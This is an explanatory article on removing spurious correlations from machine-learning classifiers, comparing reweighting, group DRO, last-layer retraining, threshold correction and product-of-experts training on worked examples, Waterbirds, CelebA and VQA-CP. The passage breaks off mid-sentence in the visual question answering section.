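# Removing spurious correlations during training or at inference: which is more reliable

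## What a spurious correlation is and where it can be removed

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the data and the label a model has to predict. The link holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. Such a feature becomes a shortcut when the model relies on it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions networks built to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in the scans of different hospitals rather than on signs of the disease.

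Developers can try to remove a shortcut during training or at inference. Training-time debiasing changes the data weights, the loss or the training procedure so that the learned weights rely less on the shortcut. Inference-time correction leaves a trained model's weights unchanged and adjusts its scores, decision thresholds or internal activations. It is hard to say in general which approach removes a shortcut more reliably, or whether using both is worthwhile, partly because one popular technique doesn't fit neatly into either category. An example small enough to work through by hand shows why.

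### Cows, camels and backgrounds

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows in the photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a synthetic version of this problem, in which the background signal has a hundred times the scale of the animal signal.

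In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 photos, 475 show cows on grass, 25 show cows on sand, 475 show camels on sand and 25 show camels on grass. A classifier that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 950 photos right, for an average accuracy of 95%. But it is wrong about every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature (here, the background) form a group, so this training set has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 0% in this example.

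Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) does nothing to prevent this. It minimises the average loss, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If *L_g* is the loss on group *g* and *p_g* is that group's share of the training data, ERM minimises the sum of *p_g L_g* over all groups, while the worst-group loss is the largest single *L_g*. The two small groups together carry 5% of the weight. Suppose another classifier ignores the background, uses the animal's shape, and is correct 88% of the time in every group. Its average accuracy is lower than the background classifier's (88% against 95%), but its worst-group accuracy is higher (88% against 0%).

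Models do not pick up every correlation of this sort. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50% on test images without this link, while one trained on unbiased images scored 96%. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, the correlated digit did almost no harm. They concluded that a shortcut hurts only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature. That now looks too strong, because *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, cites later work in which models learned the shortcut even though it was not inherently easier.

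The problem shows up on a shifted test set, where the spurious correlation in the training data is absent or reversed. With 250 photos in each group, the background classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. If 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it falls to 5%. The shape classifier's accuracy stays at 88% in both cases.

Whether grass counts as a spurious feature depends on how the model will be used. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that careless sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a correlation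 without a causal basis may also reflect a stable natural pattern and remain useful. For someone who will only ever see photos in the training proportions, ignoring the background lowers accuracy by seven points with no benefit.

### Inside the classifier

A neural network classifier has two parts, an encoder and a last layer, written *f_enc* and *f_cls* in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). The encoder turns the photo into a list of *d* numbers, called the representation. For each class, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score, called the logit. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. It corresponds to the logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 0 means even odds and a difference of 2.9 means about 19 to 1.

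A model's probabilities are calibrated on a population if they match the frequencies observed there. For example, 95% of the photos that the model gives a 95% probability of "cow" should show cows. In the invented data, 475 of the 500 photos on grass show cows, so a background classifier that assigns 95% to every grassy photo is calibrated on data like the training data. In the balanced test set, half of the grassy photos show camels, so 95% is far too high.

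Suppose the network now has both features. Let *b* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let *s* be the shape feature, +1 for cow and −1 for camel, which is correct 88% of the time whatever the background. The weights that best fit the training data are the log-odds that each feature is correct, ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the background and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2.0 for the shape. The network then computes the score 2.9*b* + 2.0*s* and answers "cow" when it is above zero and "camel" otherwise. Since 2.9 exceeds 2.0, the background determines the answer for every photo, and the network gives exactly the same answers as a classifier that uses only the background. More ordinary training on the same data would not help, because these weights already minimize the average loss.

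| Group | Photos | Score 2.9*b* + 2.0*s* | Score 2.0*s* | Score −2.9*b* + 2.0*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Average, training proportions | 1,000 | 95% | 88% | 5% |
| Average, equal groups | | 50% | 88% | 50% |

The last column shows over-correction, which means removing more than the shortcut contributed. Here, subtracting the background term twice has moved the errors from the small groups to the large ones.

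### Three places to intervene

A developer can reach the rule 2.0*s* by changing the training. Each photo in the small groups gets a weight of 19 (475 divided by 25). Cows and camels on grass then have equal total weight, as do those on sand, so the background no longer predicts the animal. The developer retrains the whole network, including its representation, on this new objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) also changes the objective, by directly minimising the loss of the worst group.

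Last-layer retraining starts from an ordinarily trained network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) discard the last layer, freeze the other layers, and fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small data set with equal groups. Fitting it on 25 further photos from each of the four groups would reduce the weight on *b* to roughly zero.

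The remaining option changes no weights. The developer subtracts 2.9*b* from each score, or sets *b* to zero inside the network before the last layer uses it. Using a different threshold for each background has the same effect. A photo on grass must then score above 2.9 to count as a cow, and a photo on sand must score above −2.9. *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) proposed thresholds of this form, one for each value of the spurious attribute, chosen on a validation set (labelled examples kept apart from the training data).

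In the invented case, all three routes end at the same rule. In practice, their results can differ because the example's assumptions may fail, above all the assumption that the network has a usable reading of the shape. If the network never formed *s*, subtracting the background leaves a score of zero for every photo, a new last layer has no shape information to use, and only new training can help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary networks had usually learned the intended feature on the standard benchmarks. But Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) later reported in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers.

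The example also assumes that the background adds a separate, known amount to the score. A real network may mix background and animal in the same features, in which case subtraction removes some of both. Reweighting requires knowing the background of the training photos, while using separate thresholds requires knowing the background of every new photo for as long as the model is in use.

A strict contrast between training and inference is misleading because last-layer retraining shares features with both. It fits weights to labelled examples, as training does, but keeps the representation of a finished model, as an inference-time correction does. Researchers classify it differently. Menon and colleagues group it with threshold correction as "post-hoc" and distinguish both from changes to training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts methods by whether they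 act on the data set, on the model or at inference time, and puts last-layer retraining in the model category, with methods that reweight the training examples.

Refitting the last layer can't be clearly classed as a training or an inference method from the algebra alone. If the last layer has weights *w* and the representation is *h*, the score is *w·h*. Replacing *w* with *w − v* gives *w·h − v·h*, the same result as leaving the model unchanged and subtracting *v·h* from its output. A refit and a score correction can therefore be the same operation. They differ in where *v* comes from, which is either a fit to labelled examples with balanced groups or a separate estimate of what the shortcut contributes. Last-layer refitting should be counted separately, because in a two-way tally its successes would go to whichever side it had been assigned to.

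### What "more reliably" means

A method that reliably removes a shortcut has to raise worst-group accuracy above what ordinary training achieves with the same base model. Most studies put worst-group accuracy first, but it can be noisy. In a group of 25 test photos, one photo changes the accuracy by four percentage points.

A correction should also keep accuracy on ordinary data, where the groups appear in the same proportions as in training. The correction in the invented example loses seven points on such data, and no method could avoid some loss, because the background does help predict the label there. Whether a reported "average accuracy" shows this loss depends on how the groups are weighted. Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which shows the loss. If the groups were weighted equally, the correction in the example would appear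 to gain 38 points.

A correction tuned against one shift may fail under a different one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on data where the make-up of the small groups changes between training and use, for instance the mix of bird species in a bird-recognition benchmark. Most of the methods compared lost worst-group accuracy on the birds. One that had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data fell by about 34.7%. On coloured digits, last-layer retraining also degraded substantially. The paper proposes a competing method, so its choice of shifts deserves some caution, but it is plausible that equal group sizes do not protect against change inside a group. A model deprived of one shortcut may also take up another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*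 points out that the usual test, accuracy on data without the known shortcut, does not show whether the model now uses the intended feature.

Another question is how much a method depends on knowing the shortcut and on careful tuning. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the groups given to training-time methods. In their X-ray data, the label was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was a pacemaker, which matched the label in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. A model that relies on the pacemaker will do worse for one sex. A developer who sees that gap may well balance the data by sex, but this leaves the pacemaker link in place. Across four image and text data sets, some groupings brought large gains and others left the model worse off than ordinary training. A developer therefore needs to know why a model performs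 worse for one population.

Methods that claim to need no group labels solve only part of the problem. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) presents one such method, but chooses its settings using a validation set with the spurious attribute labelled. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, found that existing methods without such labels failed on more realistic data. They measured how many examples carry a feature value that strongly predicts the label. In the usual benchmarks all of them do, as in the invented cow and camel photos, where every picture shows grass or sand. The share was only 8% for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photos, and 15% for race in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores. Success on data like the cow and camel photos may therefore be weak evidence that a method will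 work on data like COCO or COMPAS.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Two methods should start from the same base model, with the same architecture and pretraining and, for corrections to a finished model, the same trained weights. Otherwise one correction can look better only because it was applied to a better network.

Group labels are harder to keep equal because methods use them in different places. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Group DRO uses them for both training and tuning. Just Train Twice, which first trains a model to find the difficult examples and then gives those more weight, uses them only for tuning. Last-layer retraining uses only the validation set's labels, first to choose one setting on half of the set and then to fit the new layer on all of it. Ordinary training uses none, so when last-layer retraining beats it, some of the gain may be due to the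 extra labelled photos. A fair comparison would give the other method the same photos, whether to reweight its training, fit a last layer or choose its thresholds.

Tuning raises a similar difficulty. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with the same architecture, training strategy and settings, apart from the adjustments each method required. Sharing settings isolates the method's effect but may handicap a method that needs a different learning rate. The alternative is to give every method the same number of trials on the same validation set and let the settings differ. Either approach is defensible as long as nobody tunes on the shifted test set. Even with equal data during development, methods can differ in the information they use on new photos. Applying one threshold for grass and another for sand requires someone to identify each photo's background, while a retrained network classifies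 the photo without that information.

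## Waterbirds and CelebA: changing the training or refitting the last layer

Waterbirds is a real counterpart to the cow and camel photos. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training photos, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

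CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The model has to predict whether a person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond women make up 14% of the training photos and blond men about 1% (1,387 of 162,770).

Waterbirds and CelebA differ in their validation data, which affects the whole comparison. In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The CelebA validation set has the same skew as its training set. Sagawa and colleagues warned that the Waterbirds arrangement is unusual, because developers typically split off validation data at random from their skewed data. A method that fits anything to the Waterbirds validation set therefore gets better-balanced data than most developers would have.

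Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Changing the training

To minimise the largest group loss *L_g*, group DRO keeps a weight *q_g* for each group. At each step it draws examples from one group, computes their loss *ℓ* and multiplies that group's weight by exp(*ηℓ*), where *η* is a small step size. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the network, scaling the update by the group's weight. Suppose all four groups start at 0.25, the loss on waterbirds on land is 2 and *η* is 0.1. That group's weight is multiplied by 1.22, which makes it about 0.29 after rescaling. The weight keeps growing as long as the group's loss stays above the others'.

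Group DRO can fail when the network is large enough to memorise its training set. Sagawa and colleagues found that ResNet-50 eventually classified nearly every training photo correctly, with both ordinary training and group DRO. Once the loss is close to zero on every photo, it is also close to zero for the worst group, so group DRO has little left to improve. On CelebA, both methods gave the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

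The remedy was a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Group DRO then reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The same penalty made ordinary training worse (21.3% and 37.8%), because a network that can't fit every example gets the lowest average loss by making its errors in the small groups. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

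Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test photos. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a constant chosen on the validation set. This raised the Waterbirds figure from 84.6% to 90.5%. When *C* was too high, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse, so over-correction can happen during training as well as after it.

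Fixed weights, like the factor of 19 in the cow and camel example, are simpler, but they depend only on how rare a group is, not on how hard it is to fit. Sagawa and colleagues tested them by sampling from every group with equal probability, and got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO got 91.4% and 88.9% after a wider search over settings.

All of this assumes that someone has labelled the right groups. Alloula and colleagues found in 2025 that some groupings leave a model worse off than ordinary training does, which is a serious objection to group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier run a milder test on CelebA, in which they replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, giving 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. However,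 lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, while sex was a poor stand-in for the pacemaker in Alloula and colleagues' X-ray example. The CelebA result gives no reason to think group DRO would cope with such a poor stand-in.

Group-balanced subsampling discards photos until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains as usual. This leaves 4 × 56 = 224 photos on Waterbirds, under 5% of the training set, and 5,548 on CelebA. The background no longer predicts the bird, and there is no weight to tune, but the network has far fewer examples from which to learn everything else. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, the method still reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, which is surprisingly good given how much data it discards.

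Error-based reweighting is meant to work without group labels in training. Just Train Twice first trains a network normally and lists the training photos it misclassifies. If this network relies on the background, the list will contain many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The method then trains a second network with extra weight on the listed photos. The first network must not fit the training photos too well, because if it classifies them all correctly, the list will be empty. The developer has to decide how long to train the first network and how much weight to add.

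Developers make those choices by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that nearly all these methods relied on such tuning, including those described as needing no group labels. They argued that anyone who has group labels should use them to fit the model as well as to tune it. That argument favours their own method, but they are right about how the other methods use labels. Even ordinary training becomes a much stronger baseline when developers tune it on worst-group accuracy, so part of the gain attributed to these methods may come from the labelled validation set.

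### Correcting the finished network

Sagawa and colleagues had restrained the network to limit memorisation. In 2021, Menon and colleagues instead let it fit its training data and corrected it afterwards, with either a new last layer or new decision thresholds. They claimed success only in certain settings, where they found that larger models could improve both average and worst-case performance once corrected.

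To choose the threshold for land backgrounds, the developer sorts the validation photos taken on land by the network's "waterbird" score and looks for a cut-off at which the network is about equally accurate on waterbirds and landbirds. The developer chooses the threshold for water backgrounds the same way. Fairness researchers use a similar procedure to equalise error rates between groups of people.

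Suppose waterbirds on land mostly score between −2 and 0 and landbirds on land score below −2. With the usual cut-off of zero, the network gets nearly all of these waterbirds wrong. With a cut-off of −2, it gets nearly all of them right, although nothing inside it has changed. But if the two kinds of bird's scores on land overlap, moving the cut-off only exchanges errors on one kind for errors on the other, because it can't improve the order in which the network ranks photos with the same background.

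The adjustment has to depend on the background or the features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a method that multiplies each class's score by a single learned factor, whatever the background. It scored 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training on both.

Last-layer retraining can change the ranking because it sets a new weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's representation. In deep feature reweighting, the version by Kirichenko and colleagues, the new layer for Waterbirds is fitted to only about 500 validation photos. With four times as many weights as photos, it could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. A penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero helps prevent this, and without it worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Repeating the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaging the weights also helps. On CelebA, a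 single fit gave a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and an average of three gave 88.6%.

### What the tables show

The figures below come from Kirichenko and colleagues, except the row on fixed group weights, which comes from Sagawa and colleagues. Averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
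|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Fixed group weights | training, tuning | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group-balanced subsampling | training, tuning | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given |
| Group DRO | training, tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation photos, for training and tuning | 89.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
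| Last-layer retraining on validation photos | validation photos, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Last-layer retraining on training photos | training photos for fitting, validation photos for tuning | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| The same, with the small groups withheld from the encoder | training photos for fitting, validation photos for tuning | 89.9% | 94.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

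Last-layer retraining on validation photos and group DRO reach about the same worst-group accuracy. Retraining scores 1.5 points higher on Waterbirds and 0.6 points lower on CelebA, where the reported standard deviations for group DRO are 1.1 and 2.3 points, respectively. Both methods lower average accuracy by a few points.

The two methods use group labels in different places, however, and two other rows allow fairer comparisons.

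Spread Spurious Attribute, a training-time method, uses the same information as last-layer retraining on validation photos. It infers the groups of the training photos from the labelled validation photos, then trains using those groups. Last-layer retraining did better on Waterbirds (92.9% against 89.0%) and slightly worse on CelebA (88.3% against 89.8%).

The method in the last row uses the same label information as group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the encoder without the small groups (on CelebA, without the blond men), then fitted the last layer to a balanced sample of training photos that included them. This scored 1.5 points below group DRO on Waterbirds and matched it on CelebA. With equal labels, neither changing the training nor refitting the last layer has a clear advantage on these two datasets.

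Withholding the small groups helps because a network represents photos it has trained on differently from new ones. By the end of ordinary training, it has fitted the 56 waterbirds on land, so their representations no longer resemble those of new waterbirds on land. A last layer fitted to them therefore works less well on new photos. On CelebA, refitting the last layer with reused photos scored 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when the photos were new to the network.

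The base model matters more than the choice between the leading methods. With the same architecture and pretraining, the published worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on Waterbirds ranges from 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues to 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights tenfold, worst-group accuracy fell to 24.1%. Fitting a new last layer to that network raised it to 88.0%, which suggests that last-layer retraining is fairly insensitive to how the network was first trained. Much of Group DRO's success, by contrast, comes from finding the right penalty or stopping point.

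### Whether ordinary training already learns the right features

Kirichenko and colleagues explained these results by arguing that a network trained in the ordinary way represents the bird well but makes errors because its last layer gives the background too much weight.

Their most direct evidence comes from test photos with the background replaced by plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data scored 73.8% on the worst group of normal test photos. It scored 93.7% on the same birds against grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. When they removed the two small groups from training, so that the background predicted the bird perfectly, accuracy fell to 38.4% on normal photos but stayed at 94% on grey.

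They also found that the network's score for a full photo was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, like the score 2.9*b* + 2.0*s* in the cow and camel example. Because the background's contribution is nearly separate from the bird's, it is plausible that correcting the last layer would work, at least on Waterbirds.

On coloured digits, when the colour matched the label in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with ordinary training and 91.6% with last-layer retraining. When the colour matched in 99.5% of images, the figures fell to 0% and 80.4%. A network trained without the colour link scored 94.5%. The original network retained most of the information about the digit even when it got every image in its worst group wrong, but it retained less when the correlation was stronger.

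If the claim is right, group DRO should gain little by changing the encoder. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by fitting a new last layer to networks trained in different ways, using the same kind of balanced held-out data. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% before this step and group DRO scored 90.6%. Afterwards, they scored 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text data sets, none of the special training methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer.

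In the same experiment, retraining the last layer after group DRO helped mainly when training had been stopped too late. It recovered worst-group accuracy that those networks had lost, but it did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on a set of satellite images. There, the held-out images came from later years and helped the model adapt to those years.

The network and its pretraining did change the quality of the features. With ordinary training and a new last layer, ConvNext, a newer architecture pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Both exceed anything in the table above, but the gain can't be attributed to the correction because the base model is different.

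Pretraining also weakens Waterbirds as evidence for the claim. ResNet-50 with its ImageNet weights, a new last layer and no training on Waterbirds scored 88.2%, and the larger ConvNext scored 94%. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in the larger ImageNet, so the good bird features found after ordinary training may come from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

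### Where the useful feature is missing

This explanation does not hold on Waterbirds without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, and its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%. Refitting the last layer raised this to only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many photos, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. The few thousand photos in Waterbirds are apparently not enough for a network to learn from scratch what a waterbird looks like.

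A network can also fail to learn the intended feature because the shortcut predicts the label too well. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half, where the vehicle determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the vehicle with nearly the accuracy of a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit matched in every image, a new last layer did about as well as one fitted to the features of a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. When the bottom half also contained handwritten digits instead of vehicles, the intended feature could be recovered even with a perfect correlation. The outcome therefore depends on both the strength of the shortcut and how much harder the intended feature is to learn.

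*Freeze then Train* (2022) describes a third way to lose the intended feature. Even a perfectly learned feature can leave some noise in the label unexplained. In the paper's theory, ordinary training learns the intended feature well only if this noise is much smaller for the intended feature than for the spurious one. That condition fails if experts often disagree about a bird but the background nearly always matches the recorded label. In such cases, ordinary training made the pretrained features worse, so a developer fitting a new last layer would do better to use the original pretrained network.

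Drawing on features from all layers, as Hameed and colleagues did, offers nothing in these cases if no layer represents the feature.

Even with the feature present, a new last layer may remove only part of a network's reliance on a shortcut. Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture rather than shape. One test uses images in which the two conflict, such as a cat-shaped object with another animal's skin, and measures the share of decisions that follow the shape. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the share was 21.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues raised it to 34.0% by fitting a new last layer on photos with scrambled textures. Training the whole network on such photos removed far more of the texture reliance, raising the share to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the fully trained network.

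### How much of the gain is better-balanced data

In the Waterbirds results, last-layer retraining also has the advantage of fitting its new layer on balanced data, while ordinary training uses skewed data. Some reports in 2023 suggested that this hardly mattered, because a new last layer seemed to help even when the held-out photos were as skewed as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this apparent benefit, which LaBonte had earlier reported, but ended up disputing it.

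They first hypothesized that ordinary training maps all the training photos of a class to nearly the same representation, which the large groups dominate, while held-out photos keep their variety. They found no strong evidence of this collapse within the usual length of training and dropped the idea.

They then varied the ratio of small-group to large-group photos between 0.05 and 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total number of photos constant. The ordinarily trained networks also trained on the held-out photos, which removed the advantage of extra photos that had affected the earlier comparisons. On Waterbirds, for example, the comparison was between ordinary training on all the data and ordinary training on 80% followed by fitting a new last layer on the other 20%.

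Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It brought no gain when the two were equally balanced, and it made results worse when the held-out set was less balanced. The worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining at a given ratio closely followed that of ordinary training at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. With the natural proportions of four standard data sets, last-layer retraining without balancing likewise either matched ordinary training to within a standard deviation or did worse.

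Hill and colleagues could explain earlier successes the same way. On Waterbirds, the previous work had taken its held-out photos from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. Automatic feature reweighting, a version of last-layer retraining that needs no group labels for fitting, balances the groups indirectly, by giving each held-out photo a weight proportional to exp(−*γp*), where *p* is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct class and *γ* is a constant to tune. With *γ* set to 4, a waterbird on land with a *p* of 10% counts about 25 times as much as a waterbird on water with a *p* of 90%. This applies the idea behind Just Train Twice to the last layer alone. When *γ* is zero, the method balances the classes but not the groups.

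On CelebA and CivilComments, however, a few combinations of class balancing in the two stages beat every version of ordinary training by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suspected the particular photos selected may have mattered.

These results weaken the case that last-layer retraining is especially effective against shortcuts, but not the claim that the encoder keeps the intended feature. If it didn't, a new layer could hardly follow the balance of the held-out data so closely. Last-layer retraining also still has a practical advantage when balanced data are scarce, because it trains the encoder on the skewed training set and needs balanced photos only for the final weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead fine-tuned a whole ImageNet network on the balanced validation photos, they reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below last-layer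 retraining on each.

How to balance the held-out photos is a separate choice. A developer can discard photos from the large groups or give more weight to the small ones, and the two are not equivalent with limited data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed this for a last layer with *d* features and *n* photos, where the smaller of two classes has a share π of the photos. The customary weight for the smaller class is the ratio of the class sizes, (1 − π)/π. For normally distributed features and a squared loss, they showed that the weight which equalises the two classes' errors is larger:

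(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ), where δ = *d*/*n*.

With a 20% share and one feature for every five photos, the usual weight is 4 and the correct one is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. As the number of photos grows, δ approaches zero and the correct weight approaches the usual one. If δ reaches 2π, no weight is large enough. Within the range where the formula applies, weighting also gave lower error than discarding photos, because discarding shrinks an already small data set.

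Kirichenko and colleagues had found the opposite on CelebA. Last-layer retraining scored 67.7% when they drew validation photos from each group with equal probability, which amounts to customary weighting, and 88.3% when they discarded photos instead. Stromberg and colleagues' formula may explain the difference, though they derived it for imbalanced classes and tested it on tasks such as recognising straight hair, so applying it to groups is an extrapolation. If it does hold for groups, then with 2,048 features and a group that makes up 1% of the photos, like the blond men, no weight could equalise the errors without more than about 100,000 held-out photos. The true number is probably lower, since many of the features carry little information.

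## Visual question answering: dropping or subtracting a question-only model

Kirichenko and colleagues had to edit the Waterbirds photographs to measure what the background alone contributed. In visual question answering, the shortcut comes from the question, which the model receives separately from the image. The model picks its answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of questions about the colour of bananas. Most bananas in the training photos are yellow, so a model can answer "yellow" every time without using the image and be wrong only about the few that are green.

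A developer can therefore train a bias-only model by withholding the image. Some methods train this question-only model together with the main model and drop it after training, while another keeps it and subtracts its contribution at inference. Both approaches require the developer to know that the shortcut lies in the question, but they don't require shortcut labels on new data, since the question is always there.

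### A data set with changed answer frequencies

The standard data set, VQA v2, pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. This weakens the correlation between question and answer but doesn't remove it. The remaining correlation is the same in training and test data, so a model that exploits it still scores well.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data to create a shifted test set called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They sorted the questions into types by their first few words, such as "What color is the", then grouped questions with the same type and answer and assigned each group to either training or test. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set. The training and test images come from the same collection. In the second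 version, VQA-CP v2, 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training questions. The training and test sets differ mainly in how often each answer goes with each type of question.

Every model tested did much worse on the new split. A question-only model fell from 43.01% on VQA v2 to 15.95% on VQA-CP v2. The winner of a 2016 visual question answering competition fell from 59.71% to 36.33%, even though it had access to the image.

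### Training with a question-only model, then dropping it

The simplest form of joint training is a product of experts, which *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tests on several tasks. They first train the question-only model, which gives each answer a probability *b*. They then train the main model, which gives each answer a probability *p*. For each training question, they multiply *b* by *p* for every answer, rescale the products to add up to 1 across all answers, and calculate the loss from these combined probabilities.

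Suppose the question-only model gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1, and the untrained main model gives each 0.5. The combined probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0.11 if the banana is yellow and 2.30 if it is green, whereas the main model alone would have a loss of 0.69 in both cases. Learning to predict "yellow" therefore reduces the combined loss only a little, while learning to recognise green bananas reduces it a lot.

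This is close to an inference-time correction because, up to a constant, log *p* equals the log of the combined probability minus log *b*. If the combination fits the training data well, the main model has learned what remains after subtracting the question's contribution, so the developer can drop the question-only model and use *p* alone.

This reasoning assumes that, for any given answer, the shortcut and the other evidence are independent. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not. To each sentence pair, they added a marker that usually indicated the correct one of three labels, and a second marker that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, it indicated a label at random, so the model should have given that label a probability of 33%. After product training, the model gave it only 22.5%. The model had over-corrected during training by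 learning to cancel the bias-only model's expected errors.

Learned-Mixin, their proposed remedy, varies how much the bias-only model counts for each example. It replaces log *p* + log *b* with log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*, where *g*(*x*) is a non-negative weight that the main model learns to set. In the marker experiment, this brought the probability to 34.5%. For questions beginning "Is this a", the question-only model favours "no". The weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and zero for "Is this a photo or painting?", to which "no" is not a sensible answer.

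However, the main model can also set *g* to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. An extra term in the loss discourages this:

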